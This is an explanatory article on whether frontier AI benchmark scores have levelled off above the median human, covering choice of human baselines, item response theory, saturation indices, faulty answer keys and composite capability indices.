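# Where AI models stand against the median human, and how to measure both on one scale of difficulty

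## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Researchers judge artificial intelligence (AI) models mainly by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and each task is called an item. Many benchmarks have a human baseline, which is the score that a particular sample of people reached on the same items. Frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date, score above the human baseline on many benchmarks and far below it on others.

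People arguing about whether AI progress is slowing often claim that even where the best scores have stopped rising, they stopped above what the median person can do. This claim combines two positions that different people hold. The first is that progress has slowed. The writer Cal Newport argues in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that after the release of GPT-4, AI companies kept enlarging their models but saw diminishing returns, so they turned to extra training on particular kinds of task, which brought narrower gains. The other is that AI has already caught up with people. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, includes "surpassing human-level performance" in its first finding. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in Nature, answers yes.

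The claim combines three questions: whether the scores have stopped rising, if so, whether they stopped above the median person's score, and how many kinds of task meet both conditions.

Scores can level off for more than one reason. In saturation, the best scores are near the highest the test allows, so the test can no longer register improvement. In stagnation, they are well below that ceiling, and a better model may still raise them. It is also not settled that scores have levelled off. Stanford HAI reports a gain of 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark meant to be hard for AI and to favor human experts. But the claim applies only where scores have levelled off, so new records do not refute it. A kind of task on which the best score has levelled off below the median person's would refute it. If models trail people on a task but are still improving,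 the claim still holds, though anyone who took it to mean that AI has overtaken ordinary people would be wrong about that task.

The range of tasks matters because model abilities are uneven. Stanford HAI reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the top model on a clock-reading test read 50.6% of analog clocks correctly, against 90.1% for people. Robots succeeded in 12% of real household tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapts human test batteries to ten cognitive domains and gives GPT-5 an overall 57%, with long-term memory storage as the most serious weakness. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI with the breadth of human ability.) The Nature article acknowledges such gaps but does not treat them as decisive. Erika Johnson summarizes the reasoning in the University of California's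 account of the article: no individual person masters everything, so universal mastery cannot be a condition of general intelligence. Two people can therefore agree on all these scores and still disagree about the claim if only one of them counts tasks such as clock reading and housework.

### The median of whom

The median human is the person who scores above half of a reference population and below the other half, so the phrase has no definite meaning until that population is stated. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, popularized the phrase in 2023 when he described AGI as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a coworker", as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* reports. The words "that you could hire as a coworker" narrow the population considerably, because they exclude children, most retired people and anyone who would not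 get the job.

The median human could be the median of at least four groups: all adults, adults with at least an upper secondary education, people who have trained in the task at hand, and people who do it for a living. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes the second group.

On some tasks the choice of comparison group hardly matters. Nearly every adult can read a clock, so the median adult and the median watchmaker will score about the same. On specialist tasks the choice determines the result. The median adult cannot translate a page of Finnish or read a chest X-ray, so almost any competent system beats the median adult there, and only the comparison with translators or radiologists is informative. Models are also strong in specialist knowledge, so the tests that make them look best are the ones where beating the median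 adult is easiest.

Even the median professional may be a low bar. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that on many cognitive tasks the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the field. The argument rests on impressions and examples, but if it is right, a model could outperform half of a profession and still have most of the distance from beginner to best left to cover.

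The median person on one task is usually not the median person on the next. Burnell and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that scores above the sample median on all ten of the cognitive faculties they list. Very few people would meet that standard, although it sounds only slightly better than average. If the ten scores were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, and if every pair of scores followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be one in eleven. So a model can fall short of the median somewhere and still have a better all-round record than most individuals, which is roughly the view in the Nature article. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* treats which tasks count and which humans set the standard as open to debate, and data alone will not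 settle either question.

### Means, votes and panels

Published human baselines are rarely medians. The gap between one summary and another can be larger than the gap between people and models.

The clearest case comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave more than 900 online workers a handful of puzzles each from the corpus's public evaluation set, with three attempts per puzzle and about ten people on every puzzle. The average success rate was 64.2%, but 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. Both figures come from the same participants, and both are cited as human performance. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the ARC Prize team, which runs the benchmark, highlights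 the 99% figure. A model that scored 80% would be 16 points above the average participant and 19 points below the share of puzzles that at least one person solved. Neither figure gives the median participant's score. A third of the participants (33.8%) solved everything they tried, and a sixth (16.7%) solved nothing.

A panel score of this kind rises with the size of the panel. If only one person in five can solve an item, a panel of ten still has an 89% chance of including at least one solver, and the item then counts as solvable by humans. Requiring two solvers reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) tested undergraduates on 200 grid puzzles that draw on everyday objects and physical phenomena, with at least six people per puzzle. Average accuracy was 69%, but 96% of the puzzles were solved by at least two people. Chen, Wang and Wang add that another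 population might do worse or better, since success depends partly on knowing the objects and phenomena.

Majority votes have the same weakness. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) had panels of experts and of junior researchers sort research pitches into four grades of quality. The junior majority was right on 40.8% of pitches, about the same as the experts. Cutting the junior panels to the size of the expert panels lowered the junior figure to 36.1%, even though no individual's judgment had changed.

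Sometimes a paper reports a median, but of a narrower group than the reader would suppose. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a successor to ARC in which people and models explore small game-like environments. Ten members of the public try each environment. The scorers rank those who completed a level by how few actions they needed, then take the upper-median performer as the baseline. If four of the ten finish, the baseline is the third-best of the ten. This is a reasonable baseline for efficiency, but a poor measure of the median member of the public, who in this case did not finish the level.

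Very small human samples are a separate problem. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a human mean of 96.1% on its visual tasks and 10.6% for the best frontier model it tested, but the human mean comes from only three people. Three people drawn at random will all be above their population's median one time in eight. This would matter a great deal if the gap were five points, but it hardly matters when the gap is 85.

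Better reporting would help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to state the number of participants and any recruitment likely to bias the sample. They must also justify summarizing human results with anything other than the mean or the measure used for the model, so developers who prefer a median will often have to explain why.

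### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A percentage score doesn't separate the test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the items. *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Fang and Oberski, 2024) gives an example with one easy item and two hard ones. A test-taker who solves the easy item and one hard item has the same accuracy as one who solves both hard items, though the second has shown more proficiency. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) calls this the difference between scoring and measuring. The height of mercury in a tube can be read as a temperature only once someone understands how mercury expands with heat. A critic quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* makes a related complaint about OpenAI's model Astra, that a high benchmark score can establish strong performance on that benchmark but doesn't by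 itself put a system in a different category of intelligence.

Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that educational testers use, separates ability from difficulty. One common version gives the probability P that a test-taker answers an item correctly as

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the ability of the test-taker and b is the difficulty of the item. The two are on the same scale, which is the whole attraction: what counts is the difference between them. The letter a stands for discrimination, or how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test-takers; the larger a is, the faster P climbs as θ passes b. The letter c is the guessing floor, the chance that someone with almost no ability gets the item right anyway. On a question with four options it would be about 0.25, and on an open question it is 0. The symbol exp denotes the exponential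 function. When c is 0 and ability equals difficulty, P is exactly one half. (Nguyen and colleagues, like many testers, multiply a by a constant of 1.7 for historical reasons, so values of a from different papers need a check before anyone compares them.)

The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every θ and every b changes no probability. Testers usually fix the scale by choosing a population and setting its mean ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. If abilities follow a normal distribution, the median person then has θ = 0. Choosing a different population moves the zero and changes every difficulty value, so both "hard" and "median" are relative to the reference population.

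The formula gives two kinds of curve. The item characteristic curve, which is standard in testing, shows how the chance of answering one item correctly changes with the test-taker's ability. A human-difficulty curve shows how one test-taker's chance changes with how hard the items are for people, and is more useful for placing a model. With a = 1.5 and c = 0, the median person has an 82% chance of answering correctly on items of difficulty −1, 50% at difficulty 0, 18% at difficulty 1 and 5% at difficulty 2.

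Two models now take the same items. Model A scores 90% on the easy items, which have difficulty −1. Solving the formula for θ gives −1 + ln(9)/1.5, or about 0.465. In a normal distribution that is near the 68th percentile, so the model outscores about 68% of the population. Model B answers half of the items of difficulty 2, so its θ is 2, near the 98th percentile.

| Test-taker | Ability θ | Percentile | Score on easy items (b = −1) | Score on hard items (b = 2) |
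|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median person | 0 | 50th | 82% | 5% |
| Model A | 0.465 | 68th | 90% | 9% |
| Model B | 2 | 98th | 99% | 50% |

On the easy test the two models are nine points apart, and both would look excellent to a casual reader. On the hard test one model scores 50%, five times the other's score. That 50% may look unimpressive, but it puts the model far out in the human distribution. A high score on an easy test is therefore weak evidence of how far above the median a model is.

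Ordinary sampling error makes this worse. If the easy test has 100 items, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about six points either way, which puts Model A anywhere from the 54th to the 87th percentile. With 100 hard items, Model B is between the 96th and the 99th. Guessing also affects the percentile. If the easy items were four-option questions with c = 0.25, the median person would score 86%, and a model with 90% would be at the 60th percentile.

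The formula also shows how using a mean in place of a median can mislead. On the easy items, the population's mean score is about 75%, below the median person's 82%, because a tail of weak test-takers lowers it. A model that scores 78% on those items beats the human average but is only at the 44th percentile. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) warns of this problem in its own data, where human accuracy had a long lower tail on many of its rules, which can make the mean a lenient baseline. On the hard items, the mean is above the median because a few strong people raise it to about 10%. Model A falls just short of that mean, although it is better than two-thirds of the population.

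All of this assumes that a single θ describes the model. If a model scored 90% on the easy items and 50% on the hard ones, no single θ would produce both results with these settings, and the model's percentile would depend on the test used. A model that can win an Olympiad medal but cannot read a clock is an example. How common such cases are is an empirical question.

### Three ways to define difficulty

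To draw a human-difficulty curve somebody has to decide how hard each item is, and there are three ways to do it.

One way is to estimate b from the answers themselves. The analyst records whether each test-taker answered each item correctly, then searches for the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable. If all the test-takers are AI models, b measures difficulty for models. Estimating difficulty for people requires including people among the test-takers or linking the estimates to human results in some other way.

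Another way to measure difficulty is to time people. A task that takes a skilled worker four hours counts as harder than one that takes ten minutes, and readers can interpret the unit without a statistical model. *BRIDGE* (2026) connects this measure with the fitted parameter. It estimates difficulty from AI models' results, using the formula above with c = 0, and then aligns those estimates with human completion times so that researchers don't need a new human study for every benchmark.

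The third is the share of a population that succeeds. In the worked example, three-quarters of people solve an item of difficulty −1 and one in ten solves an item of difficulty 2. If the population and a are both known, the share can be converted into b and back. LeGris and colleagues order their ARC puzzles by this share. Until people have been tested, a written rubric may have to be used instead. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes one in which predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3 of spatial reasoning, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5.

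The time a task takes and the share of people who can do it often rank tasks the same way. Participants in *H-ARC* solved fewer of the evaluation puzzles than of the easier training puzzles, and spent longer on each attempt, 6 minutes 39 seconds against 4 minutes 19. The two rankings can also differ. Copying out a long ledger by hand takes days, but almost anyone can do it, while a good riddle may take a minute and nine people in ten may fail to solve it.

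## Where benchmark scores stop rising, and how that compares with human scores

The claim about the median human applies only where scores have stopped rising. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) is a systematic attempt to count such cases. Of the 60 benchmarks for language models it covered, 29 showed high or very high saturation. This result is narrower than a finding that half of all AI tests are finished.

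### How the researchers arrived at 29

The researchers started from 61 technical reports and similar documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Those documents used 190 benchmarks. The researchers kept the ones that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and an up-to-date leaderboard. They also drew on widely cited research papers and added some benchmarks, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. All 60 benchmarks are text-only, which excludes clock reading, computer use and housework, so the sample leans toward tasks that suit language models.

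Akhtar and colleagues also distinguish saturation from stagnation by the distance to the ceiling, but they apply either label only when the top models' scores are so close that chance could explain the differences. The ceiling is usually unknown, so they use the best score any model has reached instead. The leading model is then always at the ceiling, which makes stagnation look the same as saturation. The count of 29 therefore includes both saturated and stagnated benchmarks, and they acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice.

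They compute a saturation index S from the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, both written as fractions:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce, and m is the effective number of items. When the gap is small compared with its standard error, R is near 0 and S is near 1. The researchers call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Fourteen of the 29 benchmarks have very high saturation.

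The unusual choice is m. The textbook formula would use the number of items on the test, n. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the standard error on the biggest tests would be so small that they would hardly ever count as saturated. This choice makes a large difference. Take a test with 400 items on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%:

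| Effective number of items | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (the square root of 400) | 9.0 points | 0.22 | 0.95 | Very high |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 0.99 | 0.38 | Moderate |

Both rows use the same models and scores. Because R² is proportional to m, using the full n instead of its square root raises S to the power √n, here 20. S is never more than 1, so this can only lower it, and the number of benchmarks with high saturation can only fall. In the researchers' own check, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) kept the same label with the full n, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92). The index therefore ranks benchmarks by saturation reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to how many are saturated.

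The lower value of S doesn't show that the two models in the example differ. Even with all 400 items, the gap is only about one standard error, and statisticians usually require 1.96 before they call a difference significant. A gap between 92% and 90% would need about 1,570 items to reach that threshold. The labels don't match that standard either. "High saturation" is equivalent to "no significant difference" on a test of about 116 items, but on longer tests it also covers some benchmarks whose first and fifth models a conventional test would distinguish.

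Scores can be close together and still be rising. The index compares five models at one date, so it cannot show whether scores have plateaued. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the top four models were within 25 rating points of each other in March 2026, down from roughly 97 a year earlier, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index. By the usual chess formula, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of votes. But the leaders were all improving as the gap narrowed. The best rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503, enough for the newer model to win about 64% of votes against the older one.

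### What predicted saturation

Among the properties that Akhtar and colleagues checked, a benchmark's age and the size of its test set were most consistently associated with saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That difference alone could be due to chance, but age was associated with saturation when the researchers analyzed all the properties together. Their explanation is that developers optimize against the same fixed test year after year, but they say their data don't establish the cause.

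Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated. This is partly built into the formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error, so the same gap between models gives a lower S. The finding is still useful to test designers, since a test with too few items cannot separate good models even when they differ.

Several measures that people expect to keep a benchmark useful made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers saturated about as much as multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks in several languages looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Keeping the test questions private didn't help, although this comparison is weak because Akhtar and colleagues count four private benchmarks in one version of the paper and eight in another. Having experts write or select the items may help. Expert-curated benchmarks were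 less saturated than others of similar age, and a few, including ARC-AGI, had resisted saturation despite years of exposure. The researchers warn that age could still be distorting this comparison.

The researchers left out human scores because human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because models can pass human level and still differ from one another. Their count measures how often the leading models are hard to tell apart, but not whether those models are above the median person. Determining that requires benchmarks that include a human score.

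### Top scores next to human scores

The table lists eight benchmarks for which Stanford HAI gives both a top model score and a human score. The human scores come from people ranging from computer science students on OSWorld to the best human expert on MMMU, so they are not medians of the adult population.

| Benchmark | Task | Top model score | Date of top score | Human figure | Difference in points |
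|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 93.0% | End of 2025 | 81.2% | +11.8 |
| LongBench v2 | Questions about very long texts | 57.7% | 2025 | 53.7% | +4.0 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 88.2% | February 2026 | 88.6% | −0.4 |
| WebArena | Errands on websites | 74.3% | Early 2026 | 78.2% | −3.9 |
| OSWorld | Tasks on a desktop computer | 66.3% | Early 2026 | 72.4% | −6.1 |
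| Video-MMMU | Learning from educational videos | 66.0% | 2025 | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| GAIA | Multi-step questions for an assistant | 74.5% | September 2025 | 92.0% | −17.5 |
| ClockBench | Reading analog clocks | 50.6% | March 2026 | 90.1% | −39.5 |

GPQA Diamond is the clearest case of scores levelling off above the human score. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in late 2024 and the best score reached 93% in 2025, leaving only seven points to gain. The best model also beats the human experts on LongBench v2, but the experts were limited to 15 minutes per question, and a single early result can't show whether scores have levelled off.

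Model scores on MMMU have levelled off almost exactly at the best human expert's score of 88.6%, with the top four models scoring between 86.7% and 88.2%. That plateau is probably well above the median expert's score and certainly above the median adult's, since most adults never studied these subjects at college level.

Top model scores on the other five benchmarks are below the human figure, some by a wide margin, but on four of them scores show no sign of a plateau. GAIA went from about 20% to 74.5% between January and September 2025. OSWorld rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, and WebArena from about 15% in 2023 to 74.3%. On ClockBench, the leading model is 11 points ahead of the next one, which suggests that models have not hit a shared limit.

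Video-MMMU looks like the exception to the claim, because its best score has barely risen and is eight points below the human figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 65.8%, and the best 2025 entry scores 66.0%. But Stanford HAI's version of the leaderboard includes no 2025 flagship from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and its top entry is a small model. The best score may have stopped rising only because nobody entered the stronger models.

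Newer model scores can't always be compared with older human scores, because the tests change too. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, only 0.2 points above the human score in the table, but the match is a coincidence because the human score comes from the original OSWorld. The students took a median of about two minutes per task on that version, while Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and reported 89.3% on another version, OSWorld 2.1, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Neither score shows that models have passed people at using computers, because that would require human scores on the new tasks.

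The flattest records in the AI Index come from tests with no human figure at all. TaxEval v2 has more than 1,500 questions about tax. GPT-4o, in its version of November 2024, scores about 74.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, has the top score of 77.1%. On MortgageTax, which asks models to extract information from tax certificates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025 is within a point of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model a year later, at 69.4%. Models improved a great deal on other tests over the same period, and hardly at all on these. (Applying the saturation index to TaxEval gives about 0.98, although the top score is 23 points short of 100%, which shows how little the index has to do with ceilings.)

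Those plateaus are very likely above the median adult's score, since most people would do badly on a tax exam. They may be above or below the median score of people who prepare taxes for a living, and nobody can tell which without those people's scores on the same questions. The models may also have already answered everything that the tests can fairly score.

### Ceilings made by faulty items

A perfect solver won't get 100% on a test whose answer key contains errors. Suppose 8% of the items have a wrong answer marked as correct. Someone who answers every item correctly scores 92%, and a solver can score higher only by giving wrong answers that match the key. Good models will level off a little below 92% and appear to have stopped improving, because they have almost no correctly marked items left to get right.

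Errors in a test's answer key lower the highest score that can be reached by answering correctly. This ceiling is the same for people and models who take the same test, so their scores can still be compared, but the gap between them shrinks. If 20% of the items are faulty and everyone fails them, a true difference of ten points shows up as eight. The comparison is no longer valid when a model has seen the key during training, because it can then reproduce wrong answers that a person who knows the subject would not give. A score above the ceiling is a sign that the model has memorized part of the test.

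MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, is one of the most widely used benchmarks, but some of its questions appear to be invalid. Stanford HAI cites a review by Stanford researchers that looked for invalid questions in nine sets, four of them parts of MMLU. The review's figures for the MMLU sets were 2% in mathematics, 6% in each of two medical sets and 31% in a selection labeled as five subjects. The figure for GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, was 42%. Stanford HAI's AI Index presents these as error rates, but its chart is labeled "Precision@50", a term that normally refers to the 50 items a detection method ranks as most suspicious. If that is what it means here, the share of invalid questions across the whole test could be much lower. The figures are therefore good evidence that MMLU contains invalid questions, but only weak evidence of how much those questions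 lower the highest score a model can reach.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and a program tests the model's code to decide whether it has solved each one. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Akhtar and colleagues describe these tests as either too narrow, because they require details of one particular solution, or too wide, because they check for things that the problem description doesn't mention.

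That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the ceiling would be about 84%. In February 2026 the best score on the leaderboard that Stanford HAI uses was 76.8%, with the top ten models between 70.8% and 76.8%. Against a ceiling of 100% this looks like stagnation with a quarter of the work left to do. Against 84% the best model is only seven points short. The true ceiling could be lower still, since the auditors examined only the problems that models often failed. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which pushes scores the other way. (The AI Index says elsewhere that performance on this benchmark reached "close to 100%" in 2025. That number seems to be a percentage of a human baseline, not the share of problems solved.)

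Benchmarks written by experts can also contain such errors. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, a single one of which may take experienced mathematicians hours or days. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the corrected version Epoch AI released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Difficult problems are harder to check, and when every model fails one, it isn't obvious whether the problem is hard or contains an error.

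Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality issues, including contamination, unbalanced data and wrong answers, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. Those 40 were more saturated than the rest, but they were also about 20 months older on average. Older tests have had more time both to saturate and to attract critics, so the faults may not have caused the saturation.

### Whether frontier models as a whole have levelled off

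Scores on a single test level off even when models keep improving at a constant rate. With the IRT settings used earlier, equal steps in ability raise a model's score on a test of equally hard items from 5% to 18%, 50%, 82%, 95% and 99%. The two middle steps add 32 points each, and the last adds about four. On this test alone, progress would seem to speed up, then slow down and stop.

FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest tier, went from launch to saturation in about 14 months. At launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Stanford HAI reports that the top score had risen to 31.3% by the end of that year, achieved by GPT-5.2 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch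 AI declared the tier saturated.

Some of that rise may come from the corrections rather than from better models. Suppose 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had errors, as in FrontierMath overall, and that every error made the problem impossible to get credit for. The highest possible score would then have been 58%, and GPT-5.2 Pro's 31.3% would be 54% of the sound problems. Even under this extreme assumption, the best score rose from about half of the sound problems to nearly all of them in nine months. The median adult would presumably solve none of these problems, so this plateau, at least, is clearly above the median human score.

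A single benchmark can't settle the question for AI in general. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to do so by combining many benchmarks into one score per model, so that harder tests can still measure progress after easier ones saturate. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the pace changed in September 2024. Its earlier analysis dated the change to April 2024, with the best score rising about 8 points a year before then and about 15 afterward, though the oldest data are very uncertain.

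| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Each score has a margin of error of a few points, so beating the record by one point means little. The rise over a longer period is much too large to be noise. The 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro, the record holder in November 2025, ends at 155.1, and the interval for Claude Fable 5, seven months later, begins at 159.3. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 167, according to Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Scores rose 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, or about 16 points a year.

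The index contains one real plateau, near its start. GPT-4 led for about a year, and its successor at the top, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 0.3 points higher. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since then, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The frontier was moving again within months of early 2024, even though the data at that point suggested it had stopped.

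Newport's account of diminishing returns after GPT-4 fits part of this record. Epoch AI also tracks models that don't do extended reasoning before they answer, and the best of those improved by only 6 points a year. The faster pace came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step. This training is close to the extra training he describes. The ECI doesn't support his conclusion that overall progress slowed. Progress could still have slowed in abilities that benchmarks miss, because the index only combines tests that someone has written and run.

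Reports from November 2026 don't show scores levelling off either. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of several tests, and took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In late September the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58, according to Artificial Analysis's page on that model. Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time, so the seven-point difference may not all be progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the best score at the end of 2025 was 38.3%, Anthropic reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin. The two scores are hard to compare directly because the newer one comes from the developer and allows the model to use tools, but it leaves little reason to think scores on the exam had already levelled off.

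## Which humans the benchmark score is compared with

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports two human scores for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, while the figure for experts is 89.8%. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which was higher than the Mechanical Turk workers' score but only about half the expert figure.

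Neither the crowd workers' score nor the 89.8% expert figure is the score of a median person. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the crowd workers scored less than ten points above that. Many questions come from practice material for exams such as the US Medical Licensing Examination, which few of them would have studied for. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the expert figure without giving anyone the test. They used the accuracy of the 95th-percentile candidate on the real exams (about 87% in the medical case) and made an educated guess where they had no such data. The 89.8% therefore describes a hypothetical team with a 95th-percentile candidate for each of the 57 subjects. A median doctor would score lower on the medical questions and probably far lower on the law ones.

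AI arguably passed the median adult on MMLU in 2020, but this meant little. GPT-3 scored 26% on college chemistry, about what blind guessing gives, and most adults would probably have scored about the same.

### Questions selected on human answers

Published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, are about 22% for skilled non-experts and either 70% or 81% for experts. The non-expert score is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Part of the reason is probably that the designers chose Diamond's questions from a larger collection, based partly on how people had answered them.

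Choosing questions by how people answered them can distort the human scores. Suppose all the questions in a collection are equally hard, so that experts have a 70% chance of answering each one correctly and non-experts have a 35% chance. Two experts and three non-experts try each question, and the designers keep those that both experts got right and at least two non-experts got wrong. The recorded scores on the kept questions are 100% for experts and about 21% for non-experts. New experts and new non-experts would score 70% and 35% on the same questions, because only luck separated the kept questions from the rejected ones.

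Real questions differ in difficulty, so a real selection also picks out questions that experts know and others don't, and the distortion is smaller than in the example. The distortion disappears if new people answer the final set. If the 70% comes from experts whose answers played no part in the selection, it is the better guide to what an expert would score. The best model score, 93%, is above both expert figures, so the choice between them no longer affects the conclusion about frontier models, but it would determine whether a model that scores 75% is above or below experts.

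### Pooling people

If five people each solve 60% of the items on a test, their score as a panel depends on the scoring rule and on whether they tend to solve the same items.

| Rule for counting an item as solved | All items equally hard | Half easy (90% solve), half hard (30% solve) | All five solve the same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| At least three of the five solve it | 68% | 58% | 60% |
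| At least two solve it | 91% | 74% | 60% |
| At least one solves it | 99% | 92% | 60% |

The same five people can therefore have a "human score" anywhere from 58% to 99%. A majority vote helps only on items that most people get right. On the hard items in the third column, a majority of the five is right 16% of the time, and the vote's overall score is slightly below the average member's. Nobody can work out an individual's score from a pooled score without the individual answers.

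Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT held to get a human baseline for the benchmark. About forty people took part, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and subject experts. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours and internet access to answer 23 questions. Epoch AI paid $1,000 to the winning team, smaller prizes to the next two and $150 to other participants. The average team solved 19% of the questions, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, solved 22%.

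The model solved five of the 23 questions and the average team solved between four and five, which is no real difference on a test that short. All the teams combined solved more than the model. Epoch AI considers the average team's 19% somewhat too low as a human baseline, because no team had an expert in all four of the advanced fields. It considers the combined score of 35% too high, because people got eight attempts at each question and the model got one. Epoch AI cites evidence that the share of problems a model solves at least once also keeps rising as it gets more tries, so the combined score of eight teams should be compared with the combined score of eight model runs.

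Adjusting for difficulty didn't settle the human baseline either. The competition had a larger share of research-level questions than FrontierMath as a whole, and reweighting the results to match the full benchmark raised the human figures to about 30% and 52%. But the same method predicted that o4-mini would score about 37% on the full benchmark, where it had actually scored 19%, so Epoch AI doubts that the adjustment works. The competition also had no Tier 4 questions, so none of these figures shows how people would do on that tier, which GPT-6 Astra has saturated.

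Eight teams are also a small sample, and some other human baselines are barely larger. SimpleBench, a benchmark of everyday-reasoning questions, takes its human score from nine people. If the nine were a random sample, the population's median would lie between their second-lowest and second-highest scores about 96% of the time. If those two scores were 65% and 95%, a model that scored 80% could be above or below the median person. The nine were volunteers, so they probably weren't a random sample.

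### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize lists a human score of 98% for the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. That score comes from one of two people who tried the 100 private puzzles; the other scored 97%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that nothing suggests they were typical, and *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) attributes scores above 97% to people at the higher end of the intelligence distribution. The online workers in *H-ARC* averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, which are generally easier than the private ones.

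A preview version of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, and 88% when OpenAI spent roughly $20,000 of computing per puzzle. The version OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. AI passed the online workers' score in 2024 but took more than a year longer to pass the two testers' score.

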